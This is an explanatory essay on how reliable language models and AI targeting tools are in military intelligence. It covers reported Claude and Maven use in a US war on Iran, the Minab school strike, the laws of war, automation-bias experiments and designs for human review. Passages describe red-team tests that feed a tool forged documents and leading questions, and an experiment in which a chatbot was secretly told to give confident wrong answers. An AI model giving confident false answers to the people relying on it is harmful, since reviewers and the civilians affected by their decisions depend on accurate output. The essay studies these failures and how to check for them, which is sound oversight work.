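Language models often get rare facts wrong, such as whether two private individuals once met. If the model answers from its training alone, an officer may have no recording to check the answer against. The reporters couldn't establish whether the unit had used the model, so this remains a risk rather than a documented failure.

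Smaller language models, already in use, translate spoken Arabic into Hebrew, sort messages and pick out Palestinians who express anger at the occupation or use words that indicate "troublemaking". Commanders in the West Bank can therefore read intercepted material without knowing Arabic or asking the unit's language centres for help. These tools contribute to arrests more than to airstrikes. Israeli intelligence sources told +972 that accuracy was not necessarily the most pressing issue for arrests, because a vague suspicion is often enough to hold someone for six months without charge. Even when a model correctly detects anger, its output can help to jail someone who planned nothing. The military replied that professionals lead a rigorous process to ensure the information is as accurate as possible.

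Lavender, the system that scores people in Gaza, is not a language model, but its error rate is the only one widely reported for a system of this kind. According to +972, the army used it despite knowing that it was wrong 10 per cent of the time, and human approval served as a "rubber stamp". Shoker and Dorsey, in *Testing the Limits*, cite reports that some soldiers had only 20 seconds to validate a target from a list of 37,000. Twenty seconds isn't long enough to listen to a suspicious call. If the 10 per cent refers to people on that list, about 3,700 of them were there by mistake. If it refers to false positives among everyone screened, the list could be far less accurate, as in the earlier example of the million messages.

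### Claude in the war with Iran

Several news organisations reported that the US military used Claude in its attack on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Olson's *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (2026), reported that the model was used for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". Hours before the attack, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, but replacing it was going to take months.

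"Target identification" could mean choosing a building to bomb or finding its name in a document. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. This fits Albergotti's description of Claude as a tool for summarising documents. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* makes a stronger claim, that Claude, embedded in Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Shoker and Dorsey also write that language models helped to identify and prioritise targets in Iran.

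These accounts may describe different stages of the same work. If Claude extracted a site from a file, Maven put it on a list and an officer approved it, one reporter could say that Claude had suggested the target and another that Claude hadn't created it. Claude's exact role still matters for tracing errors, because a model that only summarises can omit a line about civilians or add a weapon that isn't in the file, while a model that ranks targets can also put the wrong building at the top. Without logs, outsiders can't tell whether Claude only summarised files or also ranked targets, or how often it was wrong.

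The only published accuracy figures for Maven are for image recognition. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), an article in Military Times, cites Pentagon data from a 2024 Bloomberg report. Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and its rate fell below 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather. These figures don't measure the accuracy of Claude's summaries, and Maven's image recognition may have improved since.

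According to Shoker and Dorsey, US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the campaign, an average of about 340 a day. If 1 per cent of those targets had been wrong, there would have been about 130 mistaken strikes. It is impossible to say how many of them a slower campaign would have avoided.

### The Minab school

The worst known mistake of the war came on its first morning, when Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Iranian officials said at least 175 people had died, most of them children. Later summaries of a Bloomberg investigation put the toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children. Many people suspected AI was involved, because news of Claude's role in the war was only days old.

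The public evidence points mainly to an old record that nobody corrected. The school stood on the same block as a base of the Revolutionary Guards' navy and had once been part of it. The New York Times found that a fence separated the two by 2016. Satellite images showed new public entrances, a sports field and walls painted blue and pink. But the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps develop targets, still coded the building as a military target in the data it passed to Central Command. Officers there used the data to create the coordinates for the strike, according to people briefed on the preliminary findings.

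An analyst had noticed the changes in 2019 but, according to a Los Angeles Times report relayed by The Decoder, recorded them in a digital tool with no link to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards without updating its entry. The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual input, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Target vetting, a review of the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target, is optional, and it is unclear whether anyone carried it out here.

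This is the correlated error from the calculation above. A second or third reviewer adds little protection if each reads the same wrong entry. Sources also told CNN that officials had ignored warnings about old intelligence and that analysts could not update all of it before the strikes began, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

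Some details are still in dispute. A Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted one person who said the building had been identified as a factory and another who said there was an arms depot in the area. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* says the school was on an AI-generated target list but calls AI's role in the strike unclear. Albergotti's sources thought the site more likely came from a list that people had compiled over decades. On either account, the record of the building was out of date.

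Investigators considered whether AI caused the error in the US strike on the Minab school in Iran. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused it, and blamed a common kind of human mistake. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* notes that the attack did not necessarily involve the Claude-powered version of Maven.

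Bloomberg's investigation in September gave AI a larger role, citing officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review who listed overreliance on AI among the causes. Vedomosti (2026), a Russian newspaper, and *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarise the findings. Maven had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, and some staff at Central Command reportedly expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but it didn't flag the school. No official responsible for reducing civilian harm had reviewed the site, and Central Command's team for that work had shrunk from ten people to one.

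Erfan's headline goes too far, because the same summary also lists outdated intelligence and staff cuts as causes. It does not describe a language model inventing or misreading anything. The AI-related fault it describes is that people trusted software to perform a check, which is closer to automation bias. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. But after the strike, the company added a feature to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. Palantir thus seems to admit that the check was worth having, though not that Maven was supposed to perform it in February.

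A language model could easily have repeated the error, and the databases it was connected to would have mattered more than the choice of model. If Claude had summarised the official record, even a faithful summary would have called the school a naval facility, because the 2019 note was in a different system. With access to the open web, Claude might have prevented the strike. Albergotti points out that an internet search could have revealed the school, and some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that they would like automatic comparisons with services such as Google Maps.

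People have made this mistake without AI. In 1999 the CIA used outdated maps to locate a Yugoslav arms agency, and American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade instead, killing three people. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) accepts that AI didn't necessarily create the faulty intelligence on Minab, but argues that such systems amplify existing failures. That is plausible for a campaign this fast. To test it, we would need to know how long reviewers spent on the school and whether they would have spent longer without Maven.

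The Pentagon's report could settle much of this. In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials meant to withhold it until after the midterm elections, according to *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026). The Pentagon does not appear to have released the report since the elections on 3 November.

### What the laws of war require

International humanitarian law sets duties for the people who plan and decide on attacks. It does not ban unreliable sources, such as the lying informants and outdated maps that commanders have always used, but three principles govern their use. The clearest written version of these principles is in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified it, but the core of the principles is also customary law, which binds all three countries.

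Distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives. A building is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. This depends on the building's role at the time of the attack, so an entry showing that it was a naval facility ten years ago isn't enough by itself. Under the protocol, an attacker in doubt about a place that normally serves civilians, such as a school, must presume that it is civilian. If a model's summary changes "possibly a barracks" to "barracks", the officer won't know that the presumption might apply.

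Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. It applies even when the target is a military objective. Suppose a file on a weapons workshop mentions that a family of six lives upstairs, and a language model leaves this out of its summary. The commander then weighs the advantage of the strike against no expected deaths instead of six. Every sentence in the summary may be true, so checking them for fabrications wouldn't reveal the omission.

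Precaution is the principle that bears most directly on unreliable sources. Human Rights Watch (2026), in its response to Minab, gives the customary rule that attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective, and must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not one. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones, so a crew under fire can check less than planners who have had a building on their list for years.

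None of the three principles sets an acceptable error rate. Lawyers judge a commander on the information reasonably available at the time, so an honest mistake is not automatically a violation. But a commander who knows that a tool often errs, or has never asked how often it does, will find it harder to defend relying on it alone. Asking the same model twice, or asking a second model to read the same file, is poor verification. A recent picture or the original recording is much better because it can show that the file is wrong.

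Shoker and Dorsey argue that technology which makes extra precautions possible can raise the standard an attacker must meet. If a machine can compare a target with current satellite images in seconds, it is difficult to call the comparison impractical. They also question decisions to speed up targeting without first understanding where the civilians are. A military could reply that delay is risky too, since an enemy may move its missiles or fire them. That argument is much stronger for striking a launcher on the move than for striking a building that has been there for a decade.

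AI can also help planners take precautions to protect civilians. According to Shoker and Dorsey, the Pentagon reports that its civilian-protection centre developed a layer of civilian data for Maven and an AI assistant, which cut the time needed to validate such data by 97 per cent in an Army exercise. No one outside the Pentagon has verified this figure. It measures speed, but a planner would also need to know how many civilian sites, such as schools, the system missed.

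Lawyers disagree about how serious a breach the Minab strike was. The Asser Institute's article argues that the failure to take precautions was so obvious, and its result so foreseeable, that it would be hard to deny at least a conscious acceptance of the risk to civilians. The public evidence does not support so strong an inference, because an analyst's note stuck in an unconnected system is also consistent with negligence. A failure to verify the target is easier to establish than intent, since the school was visible in commercial satellite images years before the strike. Amann and Dannenbaum (2026), in *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*, were still examining in November whether the strike violated humanitarian law, and they did not have the Pentagon's report.

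## Why human reviewers miss the errors

In nearly every real case described so far, a person was supposed to catch the software's mistake. An officer reviewed the Arabic translations, analysts vetted the targets, and officials did eventually stop the boarding of the Chinese ship. The protection these reviewers provide depends on how often they notice mistakes.

Psychologists have studied automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough, for decades. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of resulting error. People make an error of commission when they follow wrong advice, such as approving a strike on a shopkeeper whom the software misidentifies as an arms dealer. They make an error of omission when they overlook a problem because the software didn't flag it. Any staff at Central Command who assumed that the data on the Minab school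 was current because Maven hadn't flagged a problem made an error of omission.

### What a reviewer sees and what checking costs

A reviewer usually sees the conclusion before the evidence, for example one line stating that a ship carries nuclear components. The reviewer can accept it with a click, but checking it means opening the manifest, finding the intercepted call, perhaps waiting for a linguist, and then explaining the delay to a commander. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI favourably.

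The screen also limits what a reviewer thinks to ask. If software presents ten ranked targets, the reviewer naturally tends to ask which of the ten to strike. War on the Rocks (2026) argues that such lists can keep other targets, or the option of not striking at all, from reaching the reviewer, so that approval becomes procedural.

Fluent writing makes checking seem less necessary. A tired human analyst's draft often contains clues to its weak points, such as a vague sentence or a missing date, but a language model writes false sentences as smoothly as true ones. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that fluency and citations can hide factual errors from people evaluating a model's answers. These evaluators also reported an overwhelming mental load. According to research cited in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), people under such a load are especially likely to skip independent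 checks.

### How much one person can check

Suppose a model produces one summary a minute and a reviewer needs ten minutes to check each one properly. In an eight-hour shift without breaks, the model produces 480 summaries and the reviewer can check 48, or 10 per cent. Checking them all would take ten reviewers.

If 2 per cent of the summaries contain a serious error, the shift produces about ten bad ones. A reviewer who picks 48 at random, and never misses an error in a summary they check, will find about one, and the other nine or so will go through. The reviewer could instead spend one minute on every summary, but that is enough time only to read it, not to open the sources.

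These figures also help explain why careful people stop checking. At an error rate of 2 per cent, the reviewer finds one error per 50 checks, or about 8 hours and 20 minutes of work. On 38 per cent of shifts (0.98⁴⁸) they find none. If a better model lowers the error rate to 0.2 per cent, finding one error takes about 83 hours, and checking will feel like a waste of time. Experimental evidence fits this. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied.

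A reviewer can do better by first checking the summaries where an error would do the most harm, such as those that could lead to a strike. But it is hard to tell which summaries are most likely to be wrong when they all read equally well.

Real volumes can be much larger. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal's reporting on the war with Iran, gives an estimate that human analysts can examine at most 4 per cent of the intelligence. This is also the best argument for using the software, since the rest might otherwise go unread. A partly checked summary may well be better than an unread file, as long as nobody assumes it has been fully checked.

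### Experiments on military decisions

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they did ten rounds in which the aircraft was partly hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds to answer. In most of these rounds, they then received a recommendation from a supposed team member, either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

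After advice from an AI, people who knew least about AI had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer, compared with 25 per cent for people with a moderate background in AI and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this.

The pattern is plausible, but changing an answer isn't always a mistake, because the advice was often right. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5 in the practice rounds, barely better than chance, so many had good reason to accept help. The experiment is also weak evidence about experts, because only 25 participants correctly answered both of its factual questions about AI.

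In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment with 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the first study. They looked at the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. When the AI was wrong, the cadets followed it an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time and the civilians 18.2 per cent. The cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answer when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, but whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference.

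This is encouraging, because evidence of testing is a sensible reason to trust an adviser. The cadets were better at the task, with 77 per cent correct in practice against 52 per cent for the civilians, but the gap remained after the researchers allowed for this difference in skill. They could not establish that military training caused the gap. Identifying aircraft in a survey is also quite different from an intelligence analyst's task of reading summaries of intercepted calls.

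Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, drew attention to *Black Box Warfare* (2026), a study closer to real targeting. Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross published it in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July. They built a replica of a decision-support system used in military targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Shereshevsky (2026) reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software. The difference was greatest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. More detailed information eliminated the gap, and the researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

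The study is good evidence that soldiers do not automatically obey a computer. It is much weaker evidence that they catch its mistakes, because a person can trust software somewhat less than an officer and still approve most of the wrong targets it suggests. Measuring how often they catch mistakes would require giving participants recommendations known to be wrong and counting how many they reject. The effect of extra detail is also ambiguous. The abstract reports more thoughtful evaluation, but a smaller gap between software and officers could also mean that people had become more willing to trust the software, whether or not it was right.

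Shereshevsky urges caution about a single study and considers the pace of target production a more profound risk. In one illustration, a human-led process finds 100 legitimate targets in a year and an AI system generates 50 a day. An experiment on individual decisions can't show how the same people would judge the fiftieth target of the day. Reports of 20-second approvals in Gaza suggest they would judge it badly, although Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably incorrect.

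Other experiments also conflict with each other. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found that people who had to tell enemy fighters from civilians under uncertainty trusted robots' advice too much. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues) found that labels from image recognition software had no significant effect on decisions to shoot in simple simulated scenes, where participants felt confident in what they could see for themselves. An officer reading the translation of a call in a language they don't speak has no such confidence, and so probably depends more on the software.

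### People checking a chatbot's answers

The clearest measurements for language models come from members of the public. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people seven reasoning puzzles. Most could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some puzzles and a confident wrong answer, with a short explanation, to others.

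In the first experiment, people without the chatbot got 45.8 per cent of the puzzles right. People with access to it got 71.0 per cent right when its answer was correct, but only 31.5 per cent when it was wrong. Those who consulted it followed its wrong answers 79.8 per cent of the time. Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence from 65 to 77 per cent, even though about half of its answers were wrong.

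In the second experiment, a 30-second limit hardly changed how often people followed the chatbot's wrong answers, but those who rejected one were less likely to work out the right answer in time. In the third experiment, some participants earned a small bonus for each correct answer and learned at once whether they were right. They rejected 42.3 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0 per cent in the control group, but still accepted most of them.

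These rates probably exaggerate how often an analyst would accept a false claim. The puzzles are designed to have a tempting wrong answer, and the chatbot gave that answer. Many participants had little reason to care, and none had original documents to check the answer against.

There is little evidence from intelligence work. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*, a 2026 research review, calls human oversight the most proposed and least evaluated part of responsible AI in this field. It found only one directly relevant test, in which ten expert reviewers judged deliberately false reports on cyber threats to be genuine as often as they did authentic reports. Ten people are too few to establish an error rate, but the result gives no reason to assume that experts would do well.

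Medicine has better data on experts. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
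|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. An analyst who spends a week with an accurate chatbot might come to trust it in the same way.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found a much smaller effect in experts who estimated how much of a tissue sample was tumour. Wrong advice from an AI overturned a correct first judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7 per cent. The rate was the same under time pressure, but the resulting errors were larger. One likely reason the effect was smaller is that these experts made their own estimates before seeing the advice.

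The type of participant also matters. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks from their own work, and the studies that found the strongest bias often used online workers with no stake in the answer. A trained analyst should therefore do better than Shaw and Nave's participants, at least with enough time to check.

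### Loss of skill

Review depends on people who could do the work themselves, and heavy use of AI may leave fewer of them. A linguist who only edits machine translations gets less practice at hearing a threat in a noisy recording. If linguists lose this skill, they will miss more of the machine's errors and won't know how many they have missed.

The evidence for this is still limited. Shaw and Nave cite a 2025 study in which doctors who repeatedly relied on AI recommendations during endoscopies appeared to perform worse without AI afterwards. *Trusting the Tool* cites recent work on office tasks in which people who received fluent help from a language model felt they understood the material well but learned the least. Neither study involved intelligence analysts, but a false sense of understanding is especially worrying in someone whose job is to question a report.

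In Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots*, Admiral Pierre Vandier, who leads NATO's work on modernising its forces, warned that people who use AI more will use their brains differently and must remain able to criticise what it shows them. The article found scant evidence that the Pentagon was monitoring the effect on its users. A former senior military official suggested that the urgency of deployment might explain the lack of monitoring. The article also reports that Shaw and Nave's participants relied on AI even when they knew it was wrong, but the experiments don't show this because the participants did not know which answers were wrong. Their confidence did not fall significantly when more of the answers were wrong.

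Some loss of skill may be acceptable. Few people regret being worse at long division, because calculators are reliable. Language models are not yet reliable enough on rare facts for an agency to let its linguists and analysts lose their skills.

### Good advice that people reject

A reviewer can also do harm by overruling a machine that is right. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overruled it with their own wrong judgement. The opposite happened in 2003, when faults in the automated identification system of Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn partly blame an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

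Algorithm aversion is the rejection of good automated advice. Kahn and colleagues report that it occurred in about 44 per cent of the cadets' trials, far more often than automation bias. That figure is probably too high. The number of trials counted as aversion roughly matches the total for all the easier rounds with AI advice, so it seems to include trials in which cadets kept a correct answer that the AI had agreed with.

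A trial with doctors gives firmer evidence that people fail to use good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes the trial, published in 2024, in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76 per cent, and those without it scored 74 per cent. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors with access would have made fewer mistakes if they had deferred to it more.

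A human check helps only when the reviewer has information or expertise that the model lacks. Suppose a model is right in 95 per cent of cases, and a reviewer who glances at the same summary would be right in 85 per cent. If the reviewer overrules the model whenever they disagree, accuracy falls to 85 per cent. A reviewer who opens the original recording has better evidence and a much stronger reason to overrule the model.

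Human reviewers also have their own biases. A reader commenting on Schneier's post, citing the tables in *Black Box Warfare*, reports that being male, holding conservative politics and feeling vengeful towards the enemy were all associated with approving more strikes. Replacing the software with a human analyst would not have removed those influences.

Senior officers, at least, don't appear to trust AI blindly. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 and found that they trusted AI in strategic decisions more when it served non-lethal purposes, was more precise, and left people with some control. But an officer who favours human control in a survey may still approve a bad summary at the end of a long shift.

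### Designs that improve checking

One of the simplest improvements is to have analysts record their own judgement before they see the model's answer. For example, an analyst reads the manifest and writes down what the cargo probably is. If the model's answer is different, the analyst has a reason to look again. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which this kind of design reduced over-reliance. It takes extra time, so an agency could not use it for every summary, but it could use it for any summary that might lead to a boarding or a strike.

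Explanations help less reliably. According to the same research, they can make people rely on AI more, because a good-sounding reason can persuade even when the answer is wrong. They reduce over-reliance when they make checking the answer easier than doing the whole task alone. For example, a link to the exact ten seconds of audio makes it easy to check a claim that a call sounds threatening, but a paragraph of reasons doesn't. If such links cut the time per check from ten minutes to two, the reviewer in the earlier example could check 240 summaries in a shift instead of 48.

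Training can also help. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2024 test in which 32 US intelligence analysts tried to tell real photographs from AI-generated images. The analysts judged 40 images, took a 30-minute class on telltale faults such as malformed hands and inconsistent shadows, and then judged another 40. Their accuracy rose by 9 percentage points from 72 per cent.

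The analysts improved mostly at recognising real photographs as real, whereas earlier training had often just made people more suspicious of everything. However, every analyst took the class, so some of the improvement could have come from practice. The test took place immediately afterwards, so it couldn't show whether the improvement lasted. Spotting fake images is also a different skill from spotting false sentences, which don't have visual flaws such as malformed hands.

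Feedback had a large effect in Shaw and Nave's third experiment, but it is hard to provide in intelligence work, where the truth may take years to emerge. An agency could provide it by adding summaries with known errors to the normal flow and telling reviewers afterwards which ones they missed. Airports similarly insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. The agency would have to remove every planted summary before anyone could act on it.

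### When a human decision is a safeguard

Governments often answer worries about military AI by promising that a human will decide, but that promise is met even if the person approves the output without checking anything. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons doesn't cover software that only recommends targets or courses of action. They blame the limited scrutiny of such software on a flawed presumption that it preserves human judgement.

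Reviewers need enough time to make a real decision, so the organisation has to set its pace by how long a proper check takes. If a check takes ten minutes, five reviewers can approve at most 30 targets an hour. A commander who wants 60 must either find more reviewers or openly accept that half the targets will go unchecked. Reviewers also need access to the original evidence and enough expertise to understand it, which may mean a linguist for an intercepted call and an engineer for a cargo of frequency converters.

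Rejecting an output must not take reviewers more effort than approving it. If an officer has to justify every rejection in writing but can approve with a click, the form encourages approval. Requiring a sentence for each approval too, naming the source the officer opened, would even out the effort and leave a record for investigators.

Finally, the organisation has to measure whether review works. The share of planted errors that reviewers catch is a better measure than the share of recommendations they reject, because they might be rejecting the wrong ones. If reviewers catch 30 out of 100 planted errors, review is stopping roughly 30 per cent of errors of that kind, and a commander can decide whether that is good enough for a logistics summary or a strike. No military has published such a figure for reviewers of language-model output.

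## Tests, technical checks and rules

Reviewers do better when fewer errors reach them. Software can catch some errors before an analyst reads the answer, and testing can identify tasks a model does badly so that it isn't used for them. Both are largely optional in the US military, because few binding rules cover the reliability of language models.

### Linking each claim to a passage

Some systems link every sentence of an answer to a passage in the source material. Retrieval software numbers the passages it finds, the model puts a passage number after each sentence, and the analyst clicks the number to read the original. A second program may also compare each sentence with its passage and flag any sentence the passage does not support.

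Testers measure the quality of a model's citations with two figures. Precision is the share of citations that support the sentence they follow, and recall is the share of sentences with a supporting citation. If 18 of a summary's 20 sentences have one citation each, and 15 of those citations support their sentences, precision is 15/18 (83 per cent) and recall is 15/20 (75 per cent). Testers need both figures because a model could reach perfect precision by citing a source only for the sentence that is easiest to support.

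Linked passages make checking quicker but leave a good deal of error in place, as the research on commercial legal tools found.

Neither figure detects an omission. If an informant gives an account on page 3 of a file and withdraws it on page 90, a summary that cites only page 3 still gets a perfect score on both. To catch the omission, a tester has to list the important points in the file and check the summary for each one. This is hard to automate because someone must decide which points are important.

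Judgements are also hard to link to a source passage. A strict checker would flag "the cargo is probably for explosives" because the paper mill's manifest contains no passage about explosives, but it would also flag every sound judgement in the report. If the developer loosens the checker to let judgements through, faulty inferences will get through too.

### Abstention and stated confidence

One of the clearest measured gains comes from having a model answer twice and abstain if the answers disagree, a safeguard that Kalai and colleagues tested in 2026. For every 100 questions, it removed about 19 of Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers and 10 of its right ones. The safeguard is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good (10/19 ≈ 0.53). A false report that could lead to a boarding clearly does that much harm, but a bad suggestion in a brainstorming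 session may not. With the safeguard, about 13 per cent of the answers Gemini gave were still wrong.

The add-on from Nguyen and colleagues needs access to a model's internal signals. An agency has this access with an open model, but the makers of commercial models usually don't provide it.

A model can also answer and state its confidence. To find out what the stated confidence is worth, testers group the answers by confidence level and calculate

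calibration error = Σ (nₖ/N) × |aₖ − cₖ|

where nₖ is the number of answers in group k, N is the total, aₖ is the share of the group that is right and cₖ is the confidence that the model stated. Imagine a model that is 90 per cent confident in 200 answers, of which 140 are right, and 60 per cent confident in another 100, of which 60 are right. The error is (200/300) × 0.20 + (100/300) × 0, or about 13 percentage points. The agency could then read the model's "90 per cent" as 70 per cent, which in the vocabulary of Directive 203 changes "very likely" to "likely".

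This correction holds only for questions like those in the test, so a model that is well calibrated on published facts may still be badly overconfident about what was said in a garbled phone call.

### Asking again, or asking another model

Answering twice is the simplest form of repeated sampling. A finer version asks the same question perhaps ten times, groups the answers that have the same meaning, and calculates the entropy of the groups:

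H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

where pₖ is the share of answers in group k. If nine answers name one port and the tenth names another, H is about 0.33. If the answers name five ports twice each, H is about 1.61, and the model is probably guessing. But H is zero whenever all ten answers agree, even if they are all wrong. This is the weakness that Hakkani-Tur conceded about the CEDAR project's related method.

A second model can also check the first one's statements against the documents. The table shows how a hypothetical checker would sort 1,000 statements if it flagged 80 per cent of the false ones and 5 per cent of the true ones.

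| | 10% of statements false | 2% of statements false |
|---|---|---|
| False statements flagged | 80 | 16 |
| False statements missed | 20 | 4 |
| True statements flagged | 45 | 49 |
| Share of flags that are right | 64% | 25% |

As the first model improves, fewer errors get through, but most of the flags become false alarms. Analysts who see mainly false alarms will start to dismiss the flags. The calculation also assumes that the checker catches the first model's mistakes as reliably as any others. Two models trained on much the same text may have learned the same false claim, and the checker will then tend to approve it.

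Similar software can check for bias by sending the model a second copy of a message with the name or dialect changed, and alerting the analyst if the rating changes. Removing names is simpler but less effective, because proxies such as dialect remain.

### Labels on AI-written text

Standard 206-01 already requires US intelligence analysts to document AI as a source. A visible label might have prompted an earlier check in the ship case.

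Labelling a whole report "produced with AI assistance" will become less useful as more analysts use language models. If 95 of every 100 reports carry the label, readers learn almost nothing from it. A label on an individual claim is much more informative, especially if it records whether anybody opened the source.

Labels are also easily lost when an officer copies a sentence into a briefing slide. Some developers can add a watermark, a statistical pattern in the model's choice of words that software can later detect. Paraphrasing or translating the text weakens the pattern. Even a perfect watermark would show only that a model wrote the sentence, not whether it is true. No published study appears to have measured whether labels make intelligence officers check more carefully.

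### Testing on an agency's own files

A red team testing a tool that reads cargo manifests might ask it leading questions, add a forged document to its files or include a part with both civilian and military uses in a manifest. Like the Pentagon's medical exercise, this kind of test finds faults but doesn't measure how often the tool makes errors in ordinary work.

To estimate an error rate, testers need a large random sample of ordinary tasks. If a model makes no serious errors in n tasks, its true error rate is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. (This comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for the error rate p.) Finding no serious errors in 300 summaries therefore shows that the rate is probably below about 1 per cent, which could still mean 10,000 bad summaries in a million. Showing that it is below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 summaries with no serious errors.

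An intelligence agency could draw its sample from closed cases in which it eventually learned the truth. It would give the system only the documents that analysts had at the time, along with the search tool and instructions they use in real work. Linguists and analysts would then count the false claims and omissions separately for each language and dialect. However, cases with a known outcome may be easier than the rest. If the outcome became public, the model's training data may also include it.

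Checking 3,000 summaries at ten minutes each takes 500 hours, or just over six eight-hour days for ten people. Hegseth's goal of fielding new models within 30 days therefore leaves time for a serious test if the agency has already prepared the cases.

### Why commercial benchmarks say little about war

A system's accuracy can fall sharply when its input differs from its training data. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a report for the Brennan Center for Justice, describes a target-recognition system that the US Air Force tested in 2021. The system detected missile threats correctly only 25 per cent of the time, because the test footage was shot from a different angle than the training footage.

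Intercepted messages differ from a language model's training text. People on the phone break off sentences, use nicknames and sometimes lie because they suspect someone is listening. Toh and Ayoub warn that language models can misread sarcasm or overlook a threat in coded language, particularly outside English. A benchmark built on news articles and company reports contains few such cases.

According to Shoker and Dorsey, the companies mostly test models to compare them with competitors' or to demonstrate abilities under controlled conditions. They do not use tests on international law or military decision support to decide whether a model is safe enough to sell. Shoker and Dorsey want militaries to evaluate the whole system, including the data, the screen, the operators, the chain of command and the pace of work. The experiments on automation bias are a good reason to include the operators.

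Benchmarks are still useful for ruling models out. A model that adds unsupported facts when working from a clean two-page article is unlikely to do better with a noisy transcript.

### Who does the testing

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* reports that the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office would not say whether or how it had vetted the companies' models before the awards. An official replied that the department would assess opportunities and risks during prototyping and was "exercising risk management practices". Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's first joint AI centre, thought the official should simply have promised to work with the companies on testing.

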